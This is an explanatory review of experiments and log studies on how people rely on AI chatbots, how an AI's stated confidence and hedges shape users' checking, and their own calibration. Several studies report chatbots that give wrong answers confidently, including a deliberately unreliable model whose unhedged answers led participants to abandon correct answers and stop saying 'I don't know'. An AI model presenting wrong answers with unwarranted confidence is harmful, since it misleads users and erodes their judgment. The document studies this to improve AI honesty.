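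These results look much more hopeful than those of Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, in which people who learned that their AI was overconfident also rejected more of its good advice. But those people had only ten practice photographs and had their own guesses to weigh against the AI's. The confidence in the dot task was also far more informative than a chatbot's is likely to be. Someone who knew the pattern could have correctly judged 97% of the answers. With a weaker signal, people would need many more rounds to learn what it meant. Verbal hedges would probably take even longer to learn, since "I think" can indicate different levels of confidence in different subjects.

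### Without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people depend on feedback. People answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The chatbot had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier discussions, depending on the group.

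When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the chatbots' track records made no reliable difference. People tended to rely on the chatbot heavily from the start and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong.

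Five discussions are not many, and the questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% of them right, so people could seldom have caught the chatbot's errors themselves. Jones and colleagues note that in some earlier research, people adjusted to human advisors without feedback, for instance when the advisor's guesses were much worse than their own. Experts who use a chatbot in their own field may therefore learn when to doubt it, while novices, who have more need to know this, may not.

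The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy but not its hedging. Still, a user who can't tell that a chatbot is always wrong is unlikely to work out whether it hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong. She has to rely on what "I'm not sure" usually means, so accurate hedging matters most when she can't easily test it.

### Checking and challenging in real conversations

Biswas and Lin examined how users respond to an assistant's answers when no experiment requires them to judge each one. They collected 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message from 98,007 conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to a research collection. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies and accepted it in the rest.

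Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it was hedged. The researchers compared the ratio of checking to accepting after hedged and unhedged answers, adjusting for the model, the opening topic, the length of the answer and its position in the conversation. The ratio was 1.10 times as high after a hedged answer. If 20 users checked an unhedged answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would check a hedged one for every 100 who accepted it. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. In conversations about technical problems, the figures were 1.08 for checking and 0.86 for challenging, so users asked for support more often after a hedged answer but objected less often, relative to how often they accepted it.

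These findings don't show that hedges cause people to check answers. A model may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would have checked anyway, and the researchers had no measure of difficulty or of whether the answer was right. A hedge could also prevent a challenge by conceding a point the user was about to dispute. The small association could therefore be the net result of larger effects in opposite directions.

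The measurements are rough too. The researchers identified hedges by matching word patterns. These patterns appeared in 62% of the answers from xAI's chatbot Grok, so many matches were probably routine phrases. A language model classified the users' replies. One person reviewed 200 replies it had labeled as checking and 200 as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. That review can't show how many checks and challenges the model missed. The data also exclude users who stopped replying.

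The data also allow a limited test of whether questioning an answer becomes a habit. Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contain many disputes and others none. Within the same conversation, estimates ranged from a 2.9-point decrease in likelihood to a 7.6-point increase, depending on the method. Biswas and Lin followed conversations rather than people, so they could not test whether someone questions fewer answers after months of use.

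### How sure people are of themselves

A system's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 Americans to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI whose confidence averaged 80%, then 40 more alone. Each time, they reported their confidence in their own prediction before seeing the AI's.

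People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it (*d* = 0.42). After they stopped working with it, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than at the start (*d* = 0.30). Among people who learned after every prediction whether they had been right, the lasting change was not significant.

The AI's confidence was justified because it was right 80% of the time. But people were right only 64% of the time without it, and most were already overconfident, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their own calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate people were also slightly more confident (*r* = 0.17). That relationship disappeared once they worked with the AI and did not return afterwards. An AI's 80% confidence can therefore be accurate and still mislead people about their own ability. The experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so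 practice may explain some of the change.

Access to an AI's answers can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, most of them in the United States. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could also see answers from a language model, which the researchers had chosen because it was nearly always wrong about such details. In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining.

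| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI answers on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2, recorded answers on request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2, recorded answers on request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% |
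| 4, answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, answers shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, the only one to measure confidence, people without money at stake rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments, people without money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. At least two of the 18 recorded AI answers appear acceptable under the researchers' answer key, so someone who copied one at random each time would have been right about 11% of the time. These results suggest that most people copied the AI's answer, and that some gave up a correct answer of their own to do so.

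Putting money at stake made people request the AI's answers less often and get more questions right, but it did little to restore their willingness to answer "I don't know". Based on the second experiment's figures, people playing for money would have lost about 6 cents per question with AI and about 1 cent without it.

The participants did not know that the AI was usually wrong. Chatbots answer many film questions correctly, so believing this one may have been a reasonable habit. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. When an AI is usually right, people might also decline less often, and with good reason, but the researchers have not tested this.

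The recorded AI answers also expressed no doubt, so the experiments can't show whether people would go back to saying "I don't know" if the AI said "I'm not sure." Kim and colleagues' medical experiment suggests it might help, since people agreed less often with an AI that used first-person hedges.

Live Science's *The more that people use AI* describes a study from Aalto University in Finland in which people who used AI overestimated how well they had done, whatever their ability.

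### Whether people stop noticing hedges

If a chatbot hedges constantly, users may start to ignore its hedges. They might stop noticing a phrase that looks the same every time, an effect psychologists call habituation. Or they might still notice it but have learned that it gives them no information.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may get used to the standard disclaimers on AI answers. It adds that some users may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) recommends specific hedges in spoken navigation, such as telling a driver that the GPS signal is weak. But it cautions that repeated warnings could tire users and that constant hedging could erode trust in reliable directions. These effects are plausible, but neither paper measured them. The experiments on learning from feedback were far too short to show what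 months of hedging would do.

Computer security warnings are a close comparison. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulation by chatbots, cites a 2016 paper by Anderson and colleagues on why the brain habituates to these warnings. Hospital staff have a similar problem with patient monitors whose alarms often sound when nobody needs to act.

The comparison fits a fixed disclaimer well, because the same words appear under every answer and reading them rarely changes anything. But such a disclaimer may have little effect even at first. In the Penn State experiment, the general warning icon did not lower trust even among people who had only just started using the assistant. A hedge that appears on some answers and names the doubtful point is less repetitive, but people could overlook it more easily than an alarm.

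The dot experiment gives some indirect evidence on whether people learn to ignore hedges. When the displayed confidence was informative, people became more sensitive to it over 50 rounds. Those who were shown reversed scores and never worked out the reversal ended up with a sensitivity close to zero, which means they had stopped using the number. Participants earned money for each correct judgment and had no other information to use, so ordinary users may pay less attention. But the results suggest that poorly targeted hedges are a bigger danger than repeated ones.

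Hedges could also become easier to dismiss as models improve. The models in Sadi and colleagues' tests hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a model hedged at the same rates but was right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers would include about 105 hedged answers that were right and 12 that were wrong. A hedged answer would still be more than twice as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one, at about 10% against 4%. But a user who checked the hedged answers would find about nine out of ten correct, and might well stop checking.

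Removing needless hedges would help even if the model hedged no more of its wrong answers. If it hedged only 2% of its right answers, it would hedge about 19 right answers and still 12 wrong ones. About four in ten hedged answers would then be wrong, often enough for users to learn that they are worth checking.
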